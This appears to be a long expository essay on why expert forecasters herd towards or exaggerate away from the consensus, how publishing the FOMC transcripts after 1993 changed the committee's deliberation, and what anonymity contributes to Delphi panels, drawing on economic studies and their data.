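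### Boldness and age

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used the *Business Week* survey to test whether economists forecast with their reputations in mind. Lamont argued that their distance from the consensus should not depend on age if they cared only about accuracy, but could rise or fall with age if they cared about reputation. A young economist might make a few startling forecasts to get noticed and then turn cautious, or might wait until established before forecasting anything unusual.

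Economists in the *Business Week* survey made bolder forecasts as they gained experience, according to *The University of Chicago Magazine*'s *The Numbers Game* (1996). The data covered 118 economists and 15 econometric models from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of extra experience, an economist's forecast of growth in gross national product was another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus. That is about a quarter of the typical standard deviation among forecasters in a given year, which Marinovic and colleagues put at 0.84 points in a slightly later sample. The bolder forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy got worse as forecasters grew older and more established.

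Much of the effect came from a few people. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, but 11 who founded consulting firms named after themselves became much bolder in their forecasts. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told the magazine. Another possible explanation is that economists who come to hold unorthodox views about the economy are more likely to leave a bank and set up alone.

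Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on the Philadelphia survey, and the results contradicted Lamont's. It is tempting to conclude that economists grow bolder with age only when the public can see their names. Stark did not leave it there, however. A difference in method between the two surveys suggested a more general theory of forecasting that could account for both results. The surveys differ in several ways:

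| | *Business Week* | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Printed | Replaced by code numbers |
| Frequency | Once a year | Every quarter |
| Period forecast | The next year | The current quarter and the next four |
| Number of forecasters | About 20 in 1972, over 60 in 2004 | About 40 |
| Publicity for the best forecaster | An article with a photograph | None |

Any of these could matter. For example, an economist who answers every quarter makes many small revisions to a forecast for the same period, while one who answers annually has only one chance a year to be noticed.

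Two further surveys make published names a less likely explanation. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s half-yearly panel from 1982 to 2002. The newspaper prints each economist's name and employer beside the forecast, but the study did not find that economists became more extreme with age. It also cites a 2003 study by Pons-Novell that found no age effect in unemployment forecasts from the Livingston survey, which does not identify its respondents by name. The *Journal* study covered interest rates and the yen rather than growth, so it does not exactly repeat Lamont's test, but it suggests that printing names does not reliably make economists bolder as they age.

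### The pull towards the consensus

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why a forecaster who wants a reputation for good information might not report exactly what she believes.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, and such expectations are typically wrong by one percentage point. A forecaster also has a private clue, perhaps from talking to her firm's clients, that points to 4% and is just as reliable. Her honest forecast gives the two equal weight, which makes it 3%.

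Her clients believe she is honest and know how she combines public and private information. If she says 3%, they can work out that her clue was 4%. When the growth figure comes out, they will judge her by how close that clue was, because the 2% was available to everybody. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her clue to look a point too high. If she says 2.5% instead, the clients will infer that her clue was 3%, which is her best guess for growth. She has then *herded*, which means she has stated a forecast closer to the consensus than her information warrants, and this makes her information look more accurate than it is.

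Clients who understand this temptation will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she then cannot convey everything she knows. In one possible equilibrium she reveals only whether her clue was above or below 2%. With the numbers used here, clients would translate "above" into a forecast of about 2.56% and "below" into about 1.44%. These forecasts are not biased towards the consensus, but her wish to look well informed has made them less useful, because clues of 2.1% and 6% produce the same forecast.

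This result depends on how the clients judge her. If they could commit beforehand to judging her only by the gap between forecast and outcome, she would do best to say 3%, as under the Brier score. The result also depends on her knowing no more than they do about how good her information is. A forecaster who knows that hers is excellent has a reason to exaggerate, like Prendergast and Stole's bold newcomers.

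An older theory of herding needs at least two people. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, as summarised by Marinovic and colleagues, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Well-informed managers tend to receive similar clues, so the second manager looks badly informed if she disagrees with the first. She therefore ignores her own clue and copies him. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster has nobody to copy, and moves towards what everyone believed before she spoke. If later experts copy the first, ten who agree may provide no more information than one. If each expert instead shades her own forecast towards the consensus, the ten forecasts still draw on ten pieces of information, but the audience sees less of each.

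### The pull away from it

A prize for the single best forecast has the opposite effect. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum describe how the business press rewards winners. *Business Week* published an article about the previous year's most accurate economist, with a photograph and the firm's name. The *Wall Street Journal* also published an article about its winner, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner. Journalists had good reason to say little about the losers, since firms supplied the forecasts for free and could stop.

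Suppose a large number of forecasters compete for one prize, which everyone who turns out to be exactly right must share. All the others report honestly. The table shows how the forecaster with the 4% clue would do with different reports in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, compared with her honest report of 3%:

| Report | Chance of being right | Rivals who would also be right | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
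| 2.5% | 0.78 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 4% | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.65 |

She is less likely to be right if she says 3.5%, but if she is right she will share the prize with about half as many people. If her rivals were honest, she would do best to say 4%, as though the public forecast did not exist. But her rivals have the same incentive, and as their forecasts spread out, she gains less by doing the same. If a rival with the same clue would say 3.1%, her best reply is 3.5%. In equilibrium everyone with her clue says about 3.24%, which is still an *exaggeration*, a forecast further from the consensus than her information warrants.

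Laster and colleagues show that even forecasters with no private information may disagree in public. In their model, employers pay for accuracy and for publicity. If they pay only for accuracy, everyone reports the same expected value. If they pay only for publicity, the number of forecasters who predict each outcome is proportional to its probability. When growth of 2% has a 30% chance and growth of 4% has a 5% chance, 30 out of 100 forecasters will say 2% and five will say 4%, even though all 100 hold the same beliefs about growth.

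The model implies that forecasters with the most to gain from publicity should be furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this with twenty years of growth forecasts from the *Blue Chip* newsletter. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations stayed closest to the consensus, and independent forecasters tended to be furthest from it. Mitchell and Pearce found evidence of the same pattern in the *Wall Street Journal* panel, so a forecaster's employer seems to predict boldness better than age does.

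But Pons-Novell also found differences between industries in the Livingston survey, which does not publish forecasters' names and so gives them no publicity. Either independent economists give the same bold forecasts to every survey, or they hold more unusual views than economists at banks.

Most forecasters want both to look well informed and to win. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model. In the example, a forecaster who cares only about winning states about 3.24%. As she cares more about her reputation, her forecast falls to 3%, then to 2.5%, and finally towards 2%, where readers learn nothing from it. She reports honestly only if the two pressures cancel out.

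### Telling herding from exaggeration

Economists read the same statistics, and honest people with the same information should give similar answers, so similar forecasts do not prove herding. Honest forecasts should also vary less from year to year than growth does, because they leave out whatever nobody could have foreseen, so this smaller variation is not suspicious either.

A better test asks whether a forecaster's distance from the consensus predicts her error, where the error is the outcome minus the forecast. Given a consensus of 2% and a clue of 4%, growth will be 3% on average:

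| Report | Distance from consensus | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (herded) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3% (honest) | +1 | 0 |
| 3.5% (exaggerated) | +1.5 | −0.5 |

For a clue of 0% all the signs reverse. A herder who goes above the consensus has not gone far enough and tends to be too low, while one who goes below it tends to be too high. Her distance and her error therefore correlate positively. An exaggerator has gone too far in either direction, so the correlation is negative. For an honest forecaster there is none, because if her distance from the consensus predicted her error, she could have used it to improve the forecast. (Ottaviani and Sørensen subtract the outcome from the forecast, which reverses the signs.)

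The size of the relationship determines how much a reader should correct a forecast. If a forecaster gives her clue a weight *F* when the honest weight is *H*, her average error per point of distance from the consensus is *H*/*F* − 1. In the example, *H* is 0.5. The herder uses a weight of 0.25, which gives +1, so a reader should double her distance from the consensus. The exaggerator uses 0.75, which gives −1/3, so a reader should reduce the distance by a third.

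Marinovic and colleagues estimated these weights from 1,318 *Business Week* growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004. An honest forecaster would have given private information a weight of 0.13, but the forecasters gave it 0.27. On these estimates, a reader should have halved each forecaster's distance from the baseline. The estimated concern for reputation was so small that Marinovic and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters cared only about the contest.

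They acknowledge the limits of this estimate. The model treats the years as independent draws around a single average growth rate, so anything economists learned together about a particular year counts as private information. It also assumes that economists start from the same beliefs. If they don't, some honest disagreement will look like exaggeration. Economists who trusted their own information too much would also produce the same pattern, even if they weren't thinking about prizes.

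Carelessness can also look like exaggeration. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, considers forecasters who ignore each other but whose forecasts include some random noise. When the noise raises a forecast, the forecast is further above the consensus and the outcome is more likely to fall below the forecast, as if the forecaster had exaggerated on purpose. Clements shows that standard tests will wrongly detect strategic behaviour in many such cases. In growth and inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia survey between 1981 and 2013, he found little evidence that forecasters deliberately moved towards or away from the consensus.

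A single surprise can also affect every forecaster. If an oil shock hits after everyone has answered, 50 forecasters will miss in the same direction, and a researcher who treats their errors as 50 separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Keane and Runkle, cited by Marinovic and colleagues, questioned for this reason whether many of the biases other economists reported were statistically significant.

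Results from other groups of forecasters are mixed. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, found that forecasters in the Consensus Forecasts survey moved towards the previous period's average, and warned that a panel may converge on a wrong value this way. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found instead that analysts who forecast company earnings gave too much weight to private information on average, but mainly when it was more favourable to the company than the consensus. When it was less favourable, they overweighted it less and sometimes gave it too little weight. Simple overconfidence should affect good and bad news alike, so this looks more like strategy. An analyst's firm may want to do business with the company, so the motive seems to be something other than winning a contest or gaining a reputation for accuracy.

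Exaggeration does less harm to an average than to the individual forecasts in it. Suppose growth is going to be 4% and many forecasters have clues scattered around that figure. If all are honest, their average forecast is 3%, because each gives half the weight to the same public expectation of 2%. Someone who could see all the clues would forecast 4%. If the forecasters exaggerate as they would in the contest, their average rises to 3.24%, which is closer to 4%. If they herd, it falls to 2.5%. Herding is therefore the greater concern for an organiser who publishes only the average, while a reader who follows one well-known economist should also worry about exaggeration.

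### The cost of standing out

The two theories assume that forecasters gain or lose depending on how far they are from the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy.

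Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early, and revised their forecasts more often. Newcomers may have poorer information, which would justify staying closer to the consensus, so doing so is not by itself evidence of herding. The dismissals are stronger evidence because they give newcomers a reason to stay close whatever they know.

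Dismissals would also tend to remove the boldest newcomers, leaving more cautious veterans. Yet the veterans were bolder than the newcomers, which suggests that analysts grew bolder as their jobs became safer. This agrees with Lamont's result for *Business Week* economists and conflicts with the pattern Prendergast and Stole predicted. Marinovic and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the theories. Newcomers may not yet know how good their information is, so they would have little reason to signal it by exaggerating.

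All the analysts in this study published under their own names or their firms', so the study cannot show how they would have answered confidentially. But if fear of dismissal made newcomers herd, confidential answers should differ from public ones mainly among people early in their careers. A comparison that pools all ages could miss this effect, particularly if established forecasters are exaggerating for publicity.

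### One number for both surveys

If economists report honestly when their names are not published, the Philadelphia survey could measure their private beliefs. Researchers would only have to compare it with a named survey and attribute any difference to strategic reporting. Marinovic and colleagues think the survey's design might encourage honesty, because market participants cannot immediately judge individual forecasters, and the organisers generally keep those whose long-term accuracy is satisfactory.

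They also explain why the comparison may fail. People in the industry told them that forecasters often give the confidential survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Preparing a second forecast takes work, and a forecaster who gains nothing from an unsigned answer has no particular reason to do it. She might also worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference and realise that her public forecasts are strategic. The survey recruits people who produce forecasts for employers or clients, or used to, so most of its members probably already have a public number.

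Ottaviani and Sørensen similarly read Stark's study as confirming that forecasters face much the same incentives in named and anonymous surveys. Their reading presumably relies on Stark's more general theory, because the result about age appears to suggest the opposite.

Marinovic and colleagues also compared how far the forecasts spread out. The confidential forecasts were more dispersed than the named ones, the opposite of what we would expect if names encouraged exaggeration. They suggest that there may be more exaggeration in the confidential survey, and call for a closer look. The spread could also be wider because economists feel free to state honest but unusual views, as Croushore hoped, or because they take less care, as others feared. Dispersion alone cannot show which explanation is right.

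Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested whether economists' forecast revisions predicted their errors. They used individual forecasts from the Philadelphia survey and from *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, which names its forecasters and their institutions. If an economist raises her growth forecast and growth then tends to fall short of the new forecast, she has overreacted to the news. Individual forecasters overreacted in most of the series. Their average forecasts usually underreacted, because each economist responded too strongly to her own information but not at all to what only the others knew.

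Bordalo and colleagues fitted their model of overreaction to the 20 series, 13 from the confidential survey and seven from the named one, and found a significant effect in 17. One of the three exceptions was unemployment, which only the confidential survey covered. Overreaction therefore appeared in at least 10 of the 13 confidential series and at least five of the seven named ones, so forecasters can overreact without being publicly named.

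Bordalo and colleagues attribute overreaction to people's habit of overestimating the chance of outcomes that news has made more likely. After a few good months, a boom may come to mind too easily even if it remains improbable. If this is the cause, economists sincerely believe their exaggerated forecasts and will repeat them privately. Bordalo and colleagues mention the winner-take-all contest as a rival explanation, but overreaction appears in a survey without a public winner, which seems to count against it.

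The similarity between the two surveys is weaker evidence if economists send the same number to both. A forecaster who exaggerates to win the *Wall Street Journal*'s contest and then copies her answer onto the Philadelphia form will seem to overreact in both places, so both theories predict similar results. Researchers face this problem whenever they treat a confidential answer as a private belief, because a promise of secrecy removes a reason to distort the answer without giving forecasters a reason to reconsider it.

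Researchers could check how often this happens by matching the same person's confidential and public forecasts for the same period. This may now be possible because, according to Marinovic and colleagues, the list of people on the Philadelphia panel is available. If the two forecasts are nearly always identical, the confidential survey provides little new information about what economists privately think. If they differ, the test based on distance from the consensus could show which is closer to honest.

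An even better comparison would use questions the economists have not already answered in public, such as the chance that growth will fall below some unusual threshold. They would then have to work out a new number for the survey. The organiser could tell a randomly chosen half of the panel that their names will appear beside their answers, and promise the other half confidentiality. Because the halves are chosen at random, a difference between them could not come from the economists' employers, their age or the season in which they answered.

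## A central bank committee after its transcripts became public

In 1993 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate, went through something like this experiment, except that the change applied to all its members at once. They learned that the public would be able to read what they had said in meetings they thought were private. Researchers can now compare what the same experts said before and after, when their decisions affected the whole economy, which no laboratory study of students or volunteers allows.

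### The discovery of the transcripts

The full committee consists of seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. All 19 speak at each meeting, but only 12 vote. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reports that staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and that members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but only after typing nearly verbatim transcripts, which they kept. Most members learned about the transcripts on 15 October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be less secretive. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

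Before the change in 1993, the public could see how each member had voted and could read short summaries of the discussion that named no speakers. Everyone in the room had always known who said what, so the old transcripts record what members were willing to say in front of their chairman, Alan Greenspan, which may differ from what they privately believed. The change meant that members were also speaking to an audience outside the room.

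Greenspan had opposed publication. He told Congress that members had to be free to try out half-formed ideas, and that the record would otherwise become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

### Open disagreement with the chairman

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether members became less willing to disagree. In the meetings studied, from 1989 to 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded in turn, and the committee then voted. Using data coded from the transcripts, Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to object aloud after 1993, after controlling for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. As a check, they also examined the votes, which the committee had always published. The release of transcripts should not have affected the votes, and in their statistical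 model it did not.

The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give them for voting members, leaving out 1993 itself:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |

Spoken dissent fell by 44%, from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Dissenting votes fell by 63%, although they had been public all along, so something besides the transcripts probably made dissent rarer in these years. Meade and Stasavage's controls may account for it, but crediting publication with the whole fall in spoken dissent would be a mistake.

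Meade and Stasavage also expected fewer members to object aloud and then vote for the proposal, since a transcript would expose the inconsistency. The number who did so fell from 27 to 16, but this was roughly in line with the fall in spoken dissent. Of the members who objected aloud, 56% then voted with Greenspan in the earlier period and 59% in the later one.

### Measuring what members talked about

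Hansen and colleagues analyzed the whole conversation, not only agreement with Greenspan. They used a computer program that finds topics without a preset list. It identifies words that tend to occur in the same statements, such as words about trade or inflation, and produces 40 topics, each a weighted list of words. A word like "growth" can belong to several topics. The program then estimates how much of each member's speech in a meeting belongs to each topic.

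Some topics reveal little about a member's opinion. Every regional president reports on the local economy, for example, whatever interest rate he or she wants. So the researchers focused on topics that helped predict who would disagree with Greenspan. They measured how many of these topics a member covered and how closely the member's mix of topics matched the committee's average. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

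They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from notes prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he proposed a policy and the others reacted. Extra preparation should be most visible in the first part and conformity in the second.

On average, the policy discussion became more scripted after 1993. Members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues don't attribute all of this to publication, because the economy had also changed and the Federal Reserve had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks.

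### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues compared members who had few years in the Federal Reserve with those who had many, to isolate the effect of publication. Outsiders know little about a newcomer, so each statement they read can change their opinion of her much more than their opinion of a veteran. A newcomer is also less sure of her ability, which in models of herding gives her more reason to stay close to the group. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, said that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed tends to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

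Suppose that after 1993 a newcomer goes from mentioning eight numbers per meeting to 14, while a veteran goes from eight to ten. Whatever raised both by two, such as a fashion for technical argument, cancels out. The remaining four numbers, or half the original eight, are the estimated effect of publication on the newcomer relative to the veteran. The actual estimate for the economic discussion is close to this. The table shows the estimated effects for two members 20 years apart in experience, as a percentage of the average before the change. "Unclear" means the effect could easily be due to chance.

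| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech about data | +24% | Unclear |
| Statements | Unclear | −34% |
| Questions | Unclear | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data than before and raised topics that their colleagues were not discussing. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. This resembles the student experiments, in which people thought harder when they did not know their audience's opinion and moved towards that opinion when they knew it. On the committee, the same people did both in one meeting, depending on whether Greenspan had already told them what he wanted.

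To test these results, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to rise by 47.5% relative to veterans', almost exactly as much as after the real change. The 47.5% estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it is so close to the 48% in the table that the 48% is poor evidence of better preparation. The results for the share of speech about data and the use of numbers in the policy discussion are firmer, because both rose after the real change but had negative estimates when the 1990 date was used.

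The evidence that newcomers dissented less is also weak. The researchers predicted dissent from the topics members discussed, and the estimated effect is only about three percentage points. When they used the hand-coded record of who actually disagreed with Greenspan, the difference between newcomers and veterans had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. The fall in newcomers' statements and questions is better evidence that they became more guarded.

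### Better prepared or better behaved

A member who quotes more figures may have studied harder, or may only want to look well prepared to future readers. Hansen and colleagues measured newcomers' influence to try to tell whether they were contributing more. They adapted a method for ranking web pages, in which a page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A member counts as influential if the topics she raises appear later in the speech of other influential members.

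By this measure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993. Their relative influence on the whole committee rose by about 1% to 7%, depending on the method, and their relative influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by as much as 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, and probably larger. They add that this alone does not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

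The measure can count conformity as influence, which matters for this conclusion. Many topics stay on the agenda from one meeting to the next, so newcomers who take up their colleagues' topics will also match what the committee discusses next time. The results for influence between meetings, which are the strongest, are the most open to this objection. It applies less to influence within a meeting, which starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers had moved away from their colleagues' topics.

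In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) asked more directly whether members gave better advice. They collected 5,570 individual recommendations from 1970 to 2008 and fitted a model in which members care both about choosing the right policy and about looking like experts. They estimate that publication made correct recommendations more likely in recessions, less likely in booms, and more likely on average. The main reason is that members with a strong leaning towards high or low rates moderated it to look competent and unbiased. If so, this moderation made their recommendations more accurate even without extra preparation.

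But nobody can look up what the right interest rate was. The model estimates whether the economy needed higher or lower rates, using staff forecasts, other economic data and the pattern of members' recommendations. If most members made the same mistake, the model could classify it as the correct answer. Its estimate of accuracy is therefore much less reliable than a Brier score for forecasts with observable outcomes.

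### Other changes in the same years

Until 1994, the committee waited weeks after a meeting to issue a statement about its decisions (Todd 2016, *A Corollary of Accountability*). Once it began to announce them promptly, its members had a new reason to appear united. President Clinton also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who may have made the discussion more technical.

Hansen and colleagues guard against the second problem by concentrating on the 19 members who were in office when the transcripts came to light. Comparing newcomers with veterans also removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, but not of changes that affected newcomers more. For example, Greenspan's reputation was growing during the 1990s, and newcomers may have found him harder to contradict than veterans did, even if no one would ever read the transcripts.

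### Disagreement behind closed doors

Members may also have kept disagreeing in conversations that were not taped. Greenspan predicted that publication would lead to "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions" and that members would arrive at the formal meeting with their minds made up. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that Greenspan visited the governors individually in the week before a committee meeting. Greenspan later replaced these visits with a discussion at the governors' own meeting the day before, which Meyer remembered as "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not take part.

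If debate had moved into these conversations, open disagreement in the formal meeting should have fallen more among governors than among presidents. Swank and colleagues' counts fit this, with governors' spoken dissents falling from 17 to 5 and presidents' from 31 to 22. Iaryczower and colleagues found the same pattern over a longer period. Before the change, governors had disagreed with the chairman in 29% of their recommendations. This fell by about ten percentage points, compared with about four for presidents. However, nobody has a count of private conversations before and after 1993, so it is unclear whether they became more common. Under the model, the typical governor also seems to have cared more about reputation than the typical president, which could produce the same difference.

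Private conversations cannot easily explain the results for newcomers, because the main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan.

The presidents seem to have had a different audience in mind. After publication, but not before, their recommendations depended clearly on unemployment in their own regions. In Iaryczower and colleagues' estimates, when local unemployment was far below the national level, the typical president wanted a rate slightly above the one adopted, and when it was far above, a rate slightly below. Presidents answer to boards in their regions, and once outsiders could read the transcripts, a president had a reason to be seen defending local interests. Speaking in public may therefore lead experts to disagree more with their colleagues as they conform to people outside the committee.

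### From speech to belief

None of these members stated a probability, so we can't learn from the studies how much publication would have changed one. A member who puts the probability of a recession at 30% and one who puts it at 50% may both support the same interest rate, and either might stay silent out of tact. Still, the disagreements often concerned beliefs. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that members who seem to differ in their tolerance of inflation often differ in how many jobs they think would be lost in bringing inflation down.

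Comparing members' votes with what they said in discussion gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a public, named answer can hide. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members made in discussion differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes did. Fear of the public may not explain most of this difference. A member who has lost the argument may vote with the majority because a united committee is more effective, and may tell her colleagues so. Whatever the reason, someone who knew only the votes would have thought the committee much more unanimous than it was.

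Hansen and colleagues suggest publishing the part of a debate that benefits from preparation and keeping the rest private. The Bank of England does something similar. Its rate-setting committee argues freely on the first day of its meeting, and on the second its members read out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first.

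## Delphi panels and what anonymity contributes to them

Everyone on the Federal Open Market Committee knew who was speaking, and newcomers grew more guarded once Greenspan had proposed a policy. A committee could try to avoid this by making its members' contributions anonymous, as the Delphi method does. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, designed the method in the 1950s. Organisations have since used it to forecast new technologies and to plan schools, transport and public health. Delphi also changes several other things about a meeting, so its successes may not be due to anonymity alone.

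### How the two procedures work

In the classical version of Delphi, described in Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), a facilitator first asks each expert separately which issues matter, then turns the replies into a questionnaire. In the second round, each expert answers it alone, with numbers such as a date or a probability. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. In the third round, the experts may change their numbers, and the facilitator may ask anyone outside that range for reasons, which the others read without a name attached. The rounds continue until the answers settle. The panel's forecast is the mean or median of the final round. Most laboratory studies skip the open first round, and many leave out the reasons.

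A nominal group uses a similar procedure, but its members meet in one room. According to *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978), the members first work on the problem in silence, then take turns reading out an answer while the leader writes all the answers where everyone can see them. The members discuss the answers only after this step. When the task is to estimate a number, each member makes a new estimate alone after the discussion, and the leader averages the new estimates. These final estimates are private, but the members know who made each argument.

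### Four features in one package

Rowe and Wright list four features that define Delphi: anonymity within the panel, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and statistical averaging. An ordinary committee that talks until it agrees has none of them, so if Delphi does better, any of the four could be the reason.

Averaging alone helps a good deal. Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that the median of a group's estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates, which picking one expert at random can't guarantee. If the truth is above the median, for example, every estimate below the median is further from the truth.

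Dalkey's team at RAND tested Delphi on questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment with two groups of five graduate students, each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion group's answer on the other seven. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

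In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw a summary of the group's answers, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The anonymous feedback made the overall median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion then made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. But the discussion came after the feedback, which may already have corrected the easiest mistakes.

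Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which Delphi groups and groups free to work as they liked forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indicators and the other groups' forecasts on two. Campbell then asked all the groups to meet and discuss some of the forecasts. The discussion made seven of the Delphi groups' nine forecasts worse but improved six of the other groups' nine. So discussion may do harm mainly after people have pooled what they know, although 18 forecasts are too few to establish this.

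In their 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups, one in which they did worse and two ties. According to their 2001 chapter, Delphi did better on almanac questions in a further study, but discussion did better on forecasts. In 12 studies Delphi also beat the simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted, while it lost in two and tied in two. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the researchers reported a significant gain in accuracy from one round to the next in only five of the 12, and two of those five may have analysed the same data.

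Neither count isolates the effect of anonymity. Most of the studies behind the 12-to-two count compare a panel's last round with its first, or with the answers of people who worked alone. Answers are anonymous in both cases, so any improvement must come from the repetition and the feedback. The studies behind the five-to-one count change all four features at once.

Nominal groups are a better comparison for Delphi panels, because they also use repeated estimates, feedback and averaging but let people see who is talking. Among the studies Rowe and Wright cite, nominal groups did better in two, Delphi groups did better in one, and three found no notable difference. If anonymity were the main reason for Delphi's success, Delphi should have done better more often. But talking also lets people question each other, and this benefit could hide some harm from social pressure.

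### The same task with and without names

Boje and Murnighan ran one of these comparisons with 324 students, and published it in 1982 as *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*. Groups of three, seven or eleven made three estimates for each of four problems. In the nominal groups, members sat around a table, read out their estimates with one supporting reason, and discussed them briefly. In the Delphi groups, they sat behind partitions and received written copies of each other's estimates and reasons. Other students worked alone, and the researchers averaged randomly chosen sets of their answers. The table gives the average first and third estimates:

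| Problem | Right answer | Delphi | Nominal | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men among 100 people weighing 150 pounds | 81 | 74, then 79 | 74, then 74 | 73, then 73 |
| Men among 100 people 5 feet 8 inches tall | 64 | 65, then 72 | 71, then 77 | 68, then 71 |
| Diameter of Jupiter in miles | 86,800 | 95,990, then 173,100 | 154,000, then 198,600 | 119,600, then 136,600 |
| Dollar bills in a pound | 490 | 653, then 816 | 949, then 984 | 942, then 1,018 |

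The Delphi groups moved towards the truth on the first problem and away from it on the other three. Their confidence rose from 3.52 to 4.21 on a seven-point scale, a larger increase than among people who worked alone, whose confidence rose from 3.05 to 3.46.

On a measure that stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out, the Delphi groups were significantly more accurate than the nominal groups. The anonymity of the feedback cannot explain all of this difference, because much of the gap on the last two problems was already present in the first estimates, before anyone had heard from the others. It may not explain the rest either, since the Delphi groups communicated in writing while the nominal groups talked.

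*Experiments in group decision making, 3* (Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson, 1989) provides a cleaner test of anonymity because it compares real names with pen names in the same medium. Groups of five colleagues, all managers at a large, conservative company, discussed dilemmas in which they had to choose how much risk to accept. They met face to face, in a computer conference under their own names, and in a computer conference under pen names. The researchers expected pen names to make people less inhibited, but there was little uninhibited behaviour in either kind of conference. Groups using pen names made more cautious choices and, if anything, disagreed less about the final choice, although that difference was not statistically significant. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether pen names led to better decisions, but it does show that hiding names does not always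 make colleagues more independent.

Members of an anonymous group may know who belongs to it but not who wrote which comment (*source anonymity*), or they may not know who the other members are (*participant anonymity*). Kahai, Avolio and Sosik compared the two in a laboratory in *Meeting Impacts of Two Types of EMS Anonymity* (1995) and concluded that participant anonymity is not just a stronger version of source anonymity. In *Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions* (1998), they reported that the effect on participation, satisfaction and agreement depended on the type of anonymity and on whether members had similar opinions at the start. They also tested the usual explanation, that anonymity encourages people who would otherwise be afraid to speak, and found that inhibition did not account for the effect on participation. A Delphi facilitator who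 decides whether to publish the list of panellists is therefore choosing between two types of anonymity, and cannot assume that withholding the list will produce more candour.

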